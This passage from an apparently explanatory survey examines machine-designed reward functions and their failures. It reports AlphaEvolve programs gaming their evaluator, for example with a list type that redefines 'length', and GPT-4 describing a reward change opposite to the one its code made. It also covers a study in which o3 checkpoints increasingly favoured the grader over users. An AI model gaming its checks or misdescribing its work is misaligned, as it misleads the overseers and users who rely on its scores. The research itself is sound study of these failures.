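The best candidate counts lines of reasoning and gives 3 points for three or more. It doesn't check the answer, because the fixed rewards already do. Some other candidates failed badly. One deducted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The model learned to avoid writing the right number and solved only 5.5% of the problems. Another gave its highest reward to correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.

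Ahmadi and colleagues report their final results on the GSM8K test set, which the search also used to measure fitness. With 1,319 problems, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of 50 equally good rewards would therefore look about 3 points better than it is, not counting random variation between training runs. This bias is too small to explain a gain of 21 points.

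Formatting could explain more of the improvement, because an answer without the required tags counts as missing. With one set of three added rewards, accepting answers in any format raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report accuracy with any format accepted for the fixed rewards alone, or the untrained model's score, so it is unclear how much the model's reasoning improved.

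They credit the gain to ranked feedback because five randomly chosen candidates produced an accuracy of only 2.4%. But that draw included the reward for very short reasoning, the worst of the 50. Three candidates did extremely badly, and a random draw of five has a 28% chance of including at least one. The control shows that one bad reward can ruin a sum. To test the feedback, they would have to compare the search with 50 rewards written without any ranking.

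### Revising the reward while the model trains

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward within a single training run for writing and role-play. It represents the reward as a directed acyclic graph, a network without loops that combines scores into one final number. In some nodes, a judge model grades the answer with a continuous score, a checklist or penalties for flaws. Other nodes add or multiply the results. Training starts with a single scoring node.

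Every five training steps, a designer agent based on GPT-5.4 inspects recent answers and the scores they received. It proposes a revision if it finds evidence of one of these faults:

- *Validity.* Bad answers get high scores.
- *Coverage.* The criteria miss something that matters in the model's newer answers.
- *Informativeness.* Answers to the same prompt get nearly the same score.

The designer drafts several new graphs, and EvoRS scores the same recent answers, typically to 12 prompts, with the old graph and each new one. A new graph must run without errors and must not lower any of six reliability measures by 0.05 or more. Its scores must also be spread out, with a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05. Of the graphs that pass, EvoRS adopts the one that best repairs the fault without disturbing the scores of good answers. If none improves on the old graph,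 EvoRS keeps the old one.

EvoRS adopts a new graph without first training a model on it, so it doesn't test fitness in the usual sense. Skipping that training saves a great deal of computation, but it means the model's response to the new reward is unknown when the graph is adopted. If the model finds a way to exploit the reward, the designer has to notice this at a later inspection.

In one writing run, many answers contained word-count labels and unfilled placeholders but still scored well. At step 15, EvoRS added a node to detect these flaws and multiplied the rest of the reward by the node's score. An answer with a quality score of 0.8 and a detector score of 0.5 would then score 0.4, while a clean answer of the same quality would still score 0.8. At step 50, the designer proposed a stricter penalty for padding, but EvoRS rejected it because it pushed the scores of answers to the same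 prompt closer together.

The gain was clear in role-play. Three judge models gave the 4-billion-parameter model trained with EvoRS an average of 65.7 out of 100, compared with 60.9 for the untrained model. Training with four other reward systems lowered the score to between 58.6 and 60.0. EvoRS beat the best of these, which uses a fixed rubric for each prompt, in 145 of 194 dialogues. Its model also repeated far fewer sentences, 1.1% compared with 15.8%, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge.

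EvoRS scored 57.0 on writing, and the same rival scored 56.5. EvoRS won 502 comparisons and lost 463, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also trained a model from the start with the final role-play graph, and it scored only 60.6. The series of rewards thus mattered more than the last one, as in the early experiments with population-based training. In another test, they let the designer change the criteria but not the scoring method or the way scores combine, and the model scored 61.2. They don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much these scores would vary.

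### Rubric writers that learn

Revisions made on a fixed schedule can come too early or too late. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied a model that alternates between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics, with phases of fixed length. At the five points they checked, between 27% and 44% of the groups of answers had the same reward for every answer in the group, so the model learned nothing from them. The share was highest at the end.

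Their system, RACE, instead switches to training the rubric writer once too many groups have uniformly high scores. It skips groups whose answers are nearly the same, since no rubric could separate them, and uses groups whose answers differ but score alike. RACE did better than fixed phases on all eight tasks. However, the rubric writer is rewarded for separating two answers in the same order as the old rubric. If the old scores were equal, a tie-breaking rule sets the order, so the rubric writer may learn to separate answers without learning which is better.

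*EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric writer and the model together at every training step. *ARCO* (2026) does something similar for agents that act over many steps, and trains the evaluator so that its scores for individual steps add up to the observed outcome, which can be checked.

### Differences between the searches and missing evidence

| | DERL | Ahmadi and colleagues | EvoRS |
|---|---|---|---|
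| Proposer | A small model that learns during the search | Kimi K2, prompted with rankings | A GPT-5.4 agent with a record of earlier revisions |
| Basis for selection | Success on validation tasks after training | Accuracy on the test set after training | Scores for recent answers, without new training |
| Reward during training | Fixed in DERL-base, new each round in DERL-full | Fixed | Can change every five steps |
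| Training runs in the search | 40 to 128 short runs for DERL-base | 50 short runs | One |

The largest models these systems trained have eight billion parameters. Leading models are far more capable and may gain little from a reward that mainly teaches a small model to lay out its reasoning or use the right format. Neither DERL-base nor the search by Ahmadi and colleagues was compared with using the same computation for longer training or a larger model.

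Cost is a serious obstacle to larger searches. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a related problem in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, training a language model to propose changes to a language model's architecture, training objective or optimisation. They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals on a model with only 486 million parameters would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They therefore had a second language model predict the results, and regularly tested the proposals it rated highest to correct its predictions. Without these corrections, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

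Reward search could use predictions in the same way, but would also need real training runs to check them. To save compute, the DERL researchers also suggest searching with a small model and using the reward to train a large one, though they haven't tested this. The robot experiments with different learning algorithms showed that the best reward often depends on the learner, so a reward found with a small model would need testing against a plain outcome reward on the large one.

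## How machine-designed rewards differ from human-written ones

Most human-written rewards also come from a search, but a person runs it by hand. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, nearly all the researchers and practitioners designed their rewards by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well there but worse with a different learner. They found overfitting again when they observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study. The experts tended to judge how good each single state and action was, whereas a learning algorithm maximises total reward over time.

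That habit can produce a reward for the wrong task. Suppose an agent lives between food and water, and the designer wants it to eat. For each step, the designer gives 1 point when the agent is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is thirsty. The order is sensible, but an agent that never eats can score higher than one that does. Over 20 steps, an agent that goes back and forth might be fed for eight, hungry but not thirsty for six and thirsty for six, which earns 13.4 points. An agent that stays at the water and never eats can earn up to 18.

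In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check calculates how often a car can crash before driving scores worse than staying parked. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 for a crash, driving scores higher as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. Even under the strictest reward they could check this way, a car that crashes far more often than a drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Beating a published human-written reward is therefore weaker evidence of good design than it sounds.

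### Agreement with human rewards

Two programs can look different and compute nearly the same reward, so Ma and colleagues compared their outputs. They trained an agent on a Eureka reward and calculated both that reward and the human-written one for every step of the training run. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

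On the Isaac Gym tasks, most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but scored higher on fitness. The average correlation was lower for robots with more variables to observe and control. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, leaving more room for improvement. But the harder tasks were also less common in the published literature, so GPT-4 may have seen fewer human rewards to imitate. Tasks with more variables also allow more ways to write a reward, which could lower the correlation even when the human reward is good.

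A few Eureka rewards had a negative correlation with the human reward and still beat it. Two rewards can be negatively correlated and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose a good route takes two steps, and the human reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Add potential-based shaping without discounting, with a potential of 2 at the halfway point and 0 at both ends. The steps then earn 2 and −1. On this route the two rewards have a correlation of −1, but both add up to 1, and the shaping theorem guarantees that they rank all policies in the same order.

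A negative correlation can also come from a mistake. One Eureka reward for turning an object in a simulated hand had a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalized score of 1.45. Its rotation term is

$$e^{-0.5\,\min(q,\;1-q)}, \qquad q = \cos(\theta/2),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the object and its target. A perfect match earns 1, an error of 120 degrees earns 0.78, and an error of 180 degrees earns 1 again. The simulator can also describe the same orientation with all its numbers reversed in sign. In that case $q$ is −1 for a perfect match, which then earns 1.65.

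An agent learned a surprising amount from this formula. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Text2Touch* that Eureka added a fixed success bonus to the reward that the language model wrote. If it did so for this task, the bonus may explain much of the learning that the formula doesn't.

### Size and legibility

Field and colleagues used a modified version of Eureka to write rewards for a real four-fingered hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand has to hold an object off its palm and rotate it about a chosen axis, with the palm facing up or down. Their human-written baseline came from AnyRotate, an earlier project by some of the same researchers.

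Each search had five rounds of four rewards. Field and colleagues ran five searches for every combination of five language models and four prompts, which produced 2,000 rewards. They then trained new agents for much longer on the best reward from each combination. These agents could read everything in the simulator, so a second network learned to imitate each one using only touch and joint positions and movements. That network controlled the real hand, which handled ten household objects in episodes of up to 30 seconds.

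The table compares the human reward with those of the three models whose agents they tested on the real hand:

| | Human | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables used | 66 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Lines of code | 111 | 24 | 35 | 43 |
| Correlation with the human reward | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Full rotations, simulation | 4.92 | 5.48 | 5.46 | 5.26 |
| Seconds before the episode ended, simulation | 27.2 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
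| Full rotations, real hand | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Seconds before the episode ended, real hand | 20.0 | 23.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |

Across all five models, the generated rewards used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines as the human-written function. But the human function also determines when an episode ends, counts successes and logs some 20 measurements. Its inputs include 17 weights, which are hard-coded in the generated programs' formulas. Only about 24 of its inputs describe the hand, the object or the target, and the generated rewards use about a third as many variables as that.

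The generated programs also depend on human-written code outside them. A function that Field and colleagues wrote detects when the agent has earned a success bonus or a penalty for dropping the object, and the language model sets only the size of each. When the model couldn't set these sizes, no reward from any of the five models solved the task. Even with the best prompt, the share of episodes counted as solved ranged from 10% to 84%, depending on the model.

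In simulation, the agents with generated rewards turned the object faster but lost it sooner. This fits the fitness measure, which counted the rotation targets an agent reached. The human reward includes penalties for high torque, for moving the object sideways and for spinning it faster than a set speed. Its designers evidently wanted a gentler motion, so some of the generated rewards' advantage comes from leaving out a preference that the comparison doesn't measure.

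On the real hand, all three generated rewards led to more rotations and longer episodes than the human-written one. Field and colleagues suspect that the faster agents had learned to react to small changes in contact, and that real touch sensors give smoother signals than simulated ones, but they didn't test this explanation. DeepSeek's 38% lead in rotations comes mostly from two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction, and the human reward did better in two others. The real-hand tests used only one trained network per reward, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

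### The same variables in different formulas

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka could improve on human-written rewards by using one in place of its first reward and letting the search continue as usual. They tried this on several two-handed tasks, including some where the human reward was good and some where it was poor. The resulting reward beat both the human reward and the ordinary Eureka reward on every task. They concluded that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

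Pouring from a kettle is the clearest case. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the total distances of each hand's fingertips from the handle it should hold, and $x$ the distance between the kettle's spout and the bucket. The human reward is

$$1 + u - h_1 - h_2, \qquad u = 0.5 - 2x \ \text{ if both } h_1, h_2 < 0.7, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

GPT-4 kept all three distances and the threshold of 0.7, but changed how much each part counts:

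$$5u' - 3\big(1 - e^{-0.1h_1}\big) - 2\big(1 - e^{-0.1h_2}\big), \qquad u' = 1 - 2x \ \text{ under the same condition, otherwise } 0.$$

When the spout is 0.24 from the bucket, taking hold of both handles earns a bonus of 0.02 under the human formula and 2.6 under the revised one. Under the human formula, the bonus is negative beyond 0.25, so the agent loses reward by bringing its second hand within the threshold. During training on the human reward, the hand that should have held the bucket stayed outside the threshold, at an average distance of 0.88. The success rate was 11% with the human reward and 91% with the revised one.

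A second example complicates the hypothesis. In a task where one hand throws an object to the other, the human-written reward is $e^{-10d - 0.2\omega}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from its target and $\omega$ is its error in orientation. GPT-4 changed this to $e^{-12.5d - 0.1\omega}$, and the success rate rose from 33% to 64%. GPT-4 wrote that it was making the reward more sensitive to rotation and leaving the distance part alone, but its code made the reward less sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance.

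The fitness for this task measures only distance, so reducing the weight on orientation improves the score. The original weight may still have been right if its designer cared how the object landed. The revision changed only two constants, and a numerical optimiser could have found their new values without a language model.

### Weights that change during training

People usually fix a reward's weights before training starts. Population-based training changes them during training, as it did with the 13 event weights in Capture the Flag. Eureka is closer to human practice in this respect, because it revises the reward program only between training runs, so each agent learns from a fixed reward.

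Human designers can also write rewards that change during training. The AnyRotate reward multiplies 11 of its weights by a common factor, and a comment in the code indicates that this factor stays at zero until the agent can rotate the object. This lets the agent learn to turn the object before the penalties for effort and rough handling apply. None of the best generated rewards that Field and colleagues print has such a schedule.

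People can read a human-written schedule of reward weights in advance, but evolved weights depend on which agents win during training. The final table of weights therefore doesn't show which rewards shaped an agent's earlier habits. Finding that out requires a record of the reward weights at every stage, including those of the other agents whose networks the agent copied.

### Reward design for Gran Turismo

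Racing rewards are hard for both people and machines to design, because a good driver must be fast and fair. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used language models to design rewards for an agent meant to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. (Michel Ma, the lead author, is not the Ma of Eureka.) They compared the agent with GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent. Experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period. All the races used one car on one track in Gran Turismo 7.

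Their system has no fitness formula. Each of its four rounds goes like this:

1. *Write.* GPT-4o describes ten rewards in words and then writes the code and weights. It sees a list of the game's variables but not the game's own code.
2. *Filter.* The system keeps the five rewards that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds.
3. *Train.* An agent trains on each of the five for 300 epochs, a fifth of the length of a full run.
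4. *Compare.* GPT-4.1, which accepts images, describes up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second clips, using video and recorded data. A language model then picks the better driver in each of the ten pairs, and a statistical ranking turns these choices into an overall winner.
5. *Comment.* One of the researchers watches the winner and writes feedback for the next round.

The filter in step 2 computes each reward's average value over recorded stretches of driving and checks whether it ranks them as the model did. If a reward agrees with $P$ out of $D$ preferences, its alignment is

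$$\sigma = \frac{2P - D}{D},$$

so agreement on 30 out of 40 gives 0.5, and a random reward gives about 0.

The model's choices matched those of people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model's match rate fell to 71% with recorded data alone and to 63% with video alone, so it relied mostly on the data. The filter probably helped little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict the better agent reliably, and a whole search collected at most 40.

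Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran the full system and two simpler versions ten times each. One simpler version trains a single reward per round, and in the other a language model replaces the human's comments. Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 computer-controlled cars. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

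| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Agents with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance from the first car, in metres | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The best generated reward clearly produced a faster agent than the expert reward did, and the conduct limits favoured GT Sophy. But seven of the ten searches failed to produce an agent that beat GT Sophy, so a single search would probably fail too. The difference between three successes and one could easily be chance. Human comments made a much larger difference, because most agents broke the conduct limits without them.

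The comments also mean the search isn't fully automatic. A person no longer has to write a formula for fitness, but still has to recognise bad driving and describe it.

### How new were the racing rewards?

The ten searches trained agents on 200 generated rewards, all of which included terms for making progress along the track, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. About 91% also penalized jerky driving, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking. GT Sophy's reward addresses the same aspects of driving with eight terms. Its main collision penalty is more elaborate than most designers would attempt, because it depends on an estimate of which car was at fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity.

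The language model chose to reward much the same things as the experts did. To find out whether the formulas were similar too, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured the correlation between each generated reward and GT Sophy's, then tuned the generated reward's weights to maximize it. The correlation rose, but a clear gap remained, so the weights weren't the only difference. When they repeated the procedure with their own best reward as the reference, the average correlation after tuning was almost 1, so rewards from different searches had much the same terms and differed mainly in their weights.

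This suggests a way to repair a poor reward that takes little compute, which they tested on two unsuccessful searches. They tuned the weights of each final reward until it correlated almost perfectly with the best one, then trained new agents. One of the rewards improved. With the other, agents finished in better places but collided more. Collisions take up a small part of a race, so two rewards can presumably agree on almost every step and still differ on the ones that matter most. Neither a correlation near 1 nor a negative one reliably shows how similarly agents will behave.

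The system also produced agents for racing in reverse and for drifting as much as possible, two requests that had no existing reward to copy. One search was enough for each, though the researchers judged the results only by watching the agents.

### Did people have equal trials?

In all three comparisons, the search's budget is on record and the human designers' is not:

| | Rewards tried by the search | Rewards tried by people | Origin of the learner's settings |
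|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Up to 400 per task | Not recorded | Tuned for the human reward |
| Text2Touch | 100 per model and prompt | Not recorded | The human baseline's project |
| Gran Turismo | 20 trained per search, ten searches | Not recorded | GT Sophy |

The extra attempts probably favour the machine-designed reward, while the learner's settings favour the human-written one. Experiments by Booth and colleagues show why the settings matter. If designers tune a reward and a learner to work well together, any other reward is likely to look worse with that learner.

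A machine search can overfit in the same way, because it selects rewards that do well with one algorithm and one set of settings, over more trials than most people would run. None of the three comparisons tested the finished human and machine rewards with a different learning algorithm to see which transferred better. That test would require new training runs but no new search.

In the Eureka, Text2Touch and Gran Turismo studies, a search with a language model could find a reward that scored higher than the human-written one, but nobody gave a human expert the same number of runs.

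### A faster reward is not always easier to audit

On the two-handed tasks, agents needed fewer samples to learn with Eureka's rewards than with human-written ones. Ma and colleagues describe the generated code as easier to inspect and show two rewards for pushing blocks as an example. The human-written reward is cluttered with abandoned formulas, while Eureka's has named parts with a comment for each.

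The machine-designed reward is tidy and easy to check, but it appears to leave out the second of the task's two blocks. Each block has its own goal, yet the program measures the distance from a single object to both goals. The human-written reward is much harder to read, but it matches each goal to its own block.

Short code can also hide how a reward weighs its terms against each other. In a plain weighted sum, a unit of one term is always worth the same amount of another. A Eureka reward for opening a cabinet instead adds $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open, to two terms for gripping the handle, each at most 1. The first 0.01 of opening adds 0.22 to the reward, while the same movement starting from 0.30 adds 89. A reader has to put in numbers to see that the gripping terms matter a great deal at the beginning and hardly at all later.

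A reward can have faults like these and still train quickly and score well. Knox and colleagues applied a more useful check to driving. An auditor picks a few complete episodes, such as a clean finish, a crash and a car that never moves, adds up the reward for each, and checks whether the totals rank the episodes as people would. This takes a few minutes, doesn't require training an agent, and works equally well on 111 lines of human code and 24 lines from a language model.

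## How behaviour departs from the designer's intent, and how to detect it

Adding up the reward over a few complete episodes will expose some bad rewards, but even a sound reward doesn't guarantee the behaviour its designer wanted. The robot arm that had to hold up a cube has already shown a gap between intent and fitness, when it jerked the cube about, and a gap between fitness and reward, when it hovered over the cube. A third gap can open between the reward and what the policy pursues. Suppose the cube was red in every training episode, and the arm has learned to pick up red things. It earns full reward and full fitness while the cube is the only red thing on the table, but if someone adds a red cup, the arm may pick that up instead.

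Only the hovering lowers fitness during the search, so someone has to look for jerking and for grabbing red objects by other means.

### A faster gait that people liked less

Ma and colleagues defined fitness for the running humanoid as forward progress at each step, which doesn't specify how the robot should run. To guide the running style, they replaced Eureka's numerical summaries with a person's comments in everyday language. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward instead of 16, and the person commented on the resulting behaviour.

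One agent waddled like a duck, with its legs alternating but its torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, penalised a low one and added a reward for height. The next agent hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but it dropped the penalty for a low torso without mentioning it. The person noticed that the penalty was missing from the code and asked for it back, so watching the agent wasn't quite enough.

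Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the agent trained with the comments and one of the best agent from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the comments, although it ran a little slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

A search that selected for forward progress would have rejected the gait that most people preferred. But the study compared only two agents. The twenty votes are good evidence about those two videos, but we can't infer much from them about how effective written comments are in general.

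### Reward hacks in AlphaEvolve

The gait resulted from something missing from the fitness. A search can also find ways to score well that defeat the purpose of the fitness.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly revise a Python program and an evaluation function scores each version. It searches for solutions to mathematical problems rather than for reward functions, but its evaluation function has the same role as fitness. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

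Reward hacking was a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve. One user found that a program had defined its own type of list with a different meaning of "length". Earlier users had seen programs return an unexpected type of value, to which the evaluation function wrongly gave a high score. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, so these programs succeeded by giving the function input that its author had not foreseen.

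DeepMind added an assistant that checks each experiment for known hacks before it starts. It caught many common hacks, but others still appeared during long runs. The mathematicians learned to start with a short run, inspect the results, close any loopholes and start again. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed users and did not count the hacks, so their study doesn't show what share of experiments went wrong.

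Changing the fitness function in an outer loop raises the same problem as shaping a reward, because a reasonable change can create a new gap between the score and the designer's intent. In one conversation from the study, a user wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. The score hardly ever changed, so it gave the search little guidance. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have helped, but the user pointed out that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges as a compromise.

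### Why a stronger search makes the gap matter more

Suppose that one reward function in 1,000 leads agents to an exploit, which scores 2 on fitness and is worth nothing to the designer. The other reward functions have fitness values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is worth exactly its fitness. The search tries $n$ candidates at random and keeps the best. On average, it gets these results:

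| Candidates tried | Fitness of the winner | Worth to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 1.86 | 0.14 |

Searching more candidates helps up to about 30. Beyond that, ordinary rewards offer little further improvement, and trying more candidates mainly raises the chance of finding the exploit, while the designer sees only that the fitness keeps rising.

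Retraining new agents on the winning reward corrects for selection noise, but they will probably find the same exploit. Detecting the exploit requires a measure that the search did not select on, such as the students' preferences.

### When can a reward not be hacked?

The gap between fitness and reward is the one that an outer loop is meant to close. In simulated soccer, for example, selection on wins reduced the weight of a reward that had made players chase the ball. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out such conflicts in advance. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

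$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. An agent can then do better on one reward by doing worse on the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is then unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

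The main theorem shows that if the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. In the example, suppose the robot cleans each room with some probability. Policy A cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Policy B cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The reward for the attic and bedroom gives A 0.5 and B 0.4, while the owner values A at 0.5 and B at 1.4.

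The theorem holds because expected return is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these counts raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since those can vary slightly too. With a finite list of policies that behave differently, however, some unhackable reward always exists that neither copies the original ranking nor treats all policies alike.

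The theorem covers finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Within those limits, almost any reward that a search returns is hackable with respect to its fitness, unless it preserves the whole ranking of policies, as potential-based shaping does.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because it only means that a bad trade-off exists somewhere, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better one should apply only to reasonable substitutes for the true reward and should say how badly an agent must do before it counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition. The substitute $\tilde r$ must correlate with the true reward $r$ under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,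 and it is hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy for the substitute.

An outer loop runs something close to this test whenever it compares a new agent's fitness with that of an existing agent, such as one trained on the human-written reward. But it tests only the policies that training reaches within the search's budget, and a larger network or a longer run may reach others.

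### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of varying capability on the flawed rewards, mostly by changing the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured their performance on the true rewards. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

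In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The aim was to keep commutes short, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the highway carried far more cars than the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer because some passengers were stuck.

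The kind of flaw seems to matter, although there are only nine cases. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the flawed reward had the right terms but the wrong weights, and in four of the five where the flawed reward measured a different quantity or covered only part of the road. A search that tunes weights can correct wrong weights but can't add a missing quantity.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's choices with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more unusual than a good one, so random guessing would score 50%. On the COVID task, one detector scored 88% and another 45%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

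These agents are old and small, and Pan and colleagues made the rewards flawed on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often searched rewards fail. But the experiment shows why a good result from a small agent may not carry over to a larger one. This matters for reward search because testing candidates on small models or short runs is an obvious way to save compute.

### How rewards written by language models fail

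Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked for recurring faults in rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds. In a typical task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common faults and a rarer one:

- *Reward flooding.* Small, frequent rewards outweigh the one for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time.
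- *Misunderstanding the environment.* The program uses the wrong number for an action, for example, or reads a variable that the documentation doesn't list. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the environment fully.
- *Weak shaping.* The bonuses are too small to affect learning.

The system trains an agent for 500 episodes and then applies simple rules. It warns of possible flooding if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, and of weak shaping if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. A third rule detects stalled learning but needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these short tests. The language model receives the warnings and rewrites the reward, up to three times.

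On the larger key-and-door task, success rose from 58% with the model's first attempts to 98% after revision. Much of the gain seems to come from telling the model about common faults rather than from the specific warnings. Revision with a list of faults but no warnings reached 88%, and revision with only the training numbers reached 69%. When models were also given the list of faults and a full description of the environment for their first attempts, revision gave no statistically clear gain for any of three language models on either of two tasks.

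The flooding rule also gives false alarms. Simulated running has no success signal, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of about 2,000 and warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. A warning from a rule like this is a reason to inspect a reward, but it shouldn't trigger automatic rejection.

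### What the policy has learned to pursue

A person can read a reward function, but that doesn't reveal what the trained policy pursues, which is encoded in the network's weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the objective used in training from an objective that the trained network may itself pursue. The reward shapes the network only during training, and afterwards the agent acts without it.

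A robot arm meant to lift a cube may learn to lift red things instead. Both goals earn the same reward as long as the cube is the only red object, and the outer loop can't tell them apart either if it measures fitness in the same environments. One way to test the arm is to put a blue cube and a red cup on the table. If it lifts the cup smoothly, it has probably learned the wrong goal. If it fumbles with both, it may only lack practice with new objects.

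Evolution can widen this gap. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from those evaluations. At first, newborns need good evaluations to learn how to behave. Once creatures inherit good behaviour directly, they have less to learn, and a mutation that damages the evaluation network does them little harm. Selection may then stop removing such mutations, so the evaluations can get worse while the behaviour stays good.

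Population-based training could have the same effect, because an agent copies a trained policy along with the reward weights. In Capture the Flag, each copied weight had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and an agent could copy at most about 450 times. A weight that no longer affected winning would change about 22 times over that many copies, and this drift alone would leave it at least double its starting value about 12% of the time. Two of the three weights that DeepMind plotted roughly doubled. Selection may well have caused this, but the final weights are poor evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

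### Do language models learn to please the grader?

A language model can also have beliefs about how its training works. It may then aim for whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tests for this by changing the model's beliefs.

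Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python. If it then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them too. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark and colleagues train the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another, then check whose preference the model follows.

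In the test, later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, though it comes from a single run, and safety training might have changed the result.

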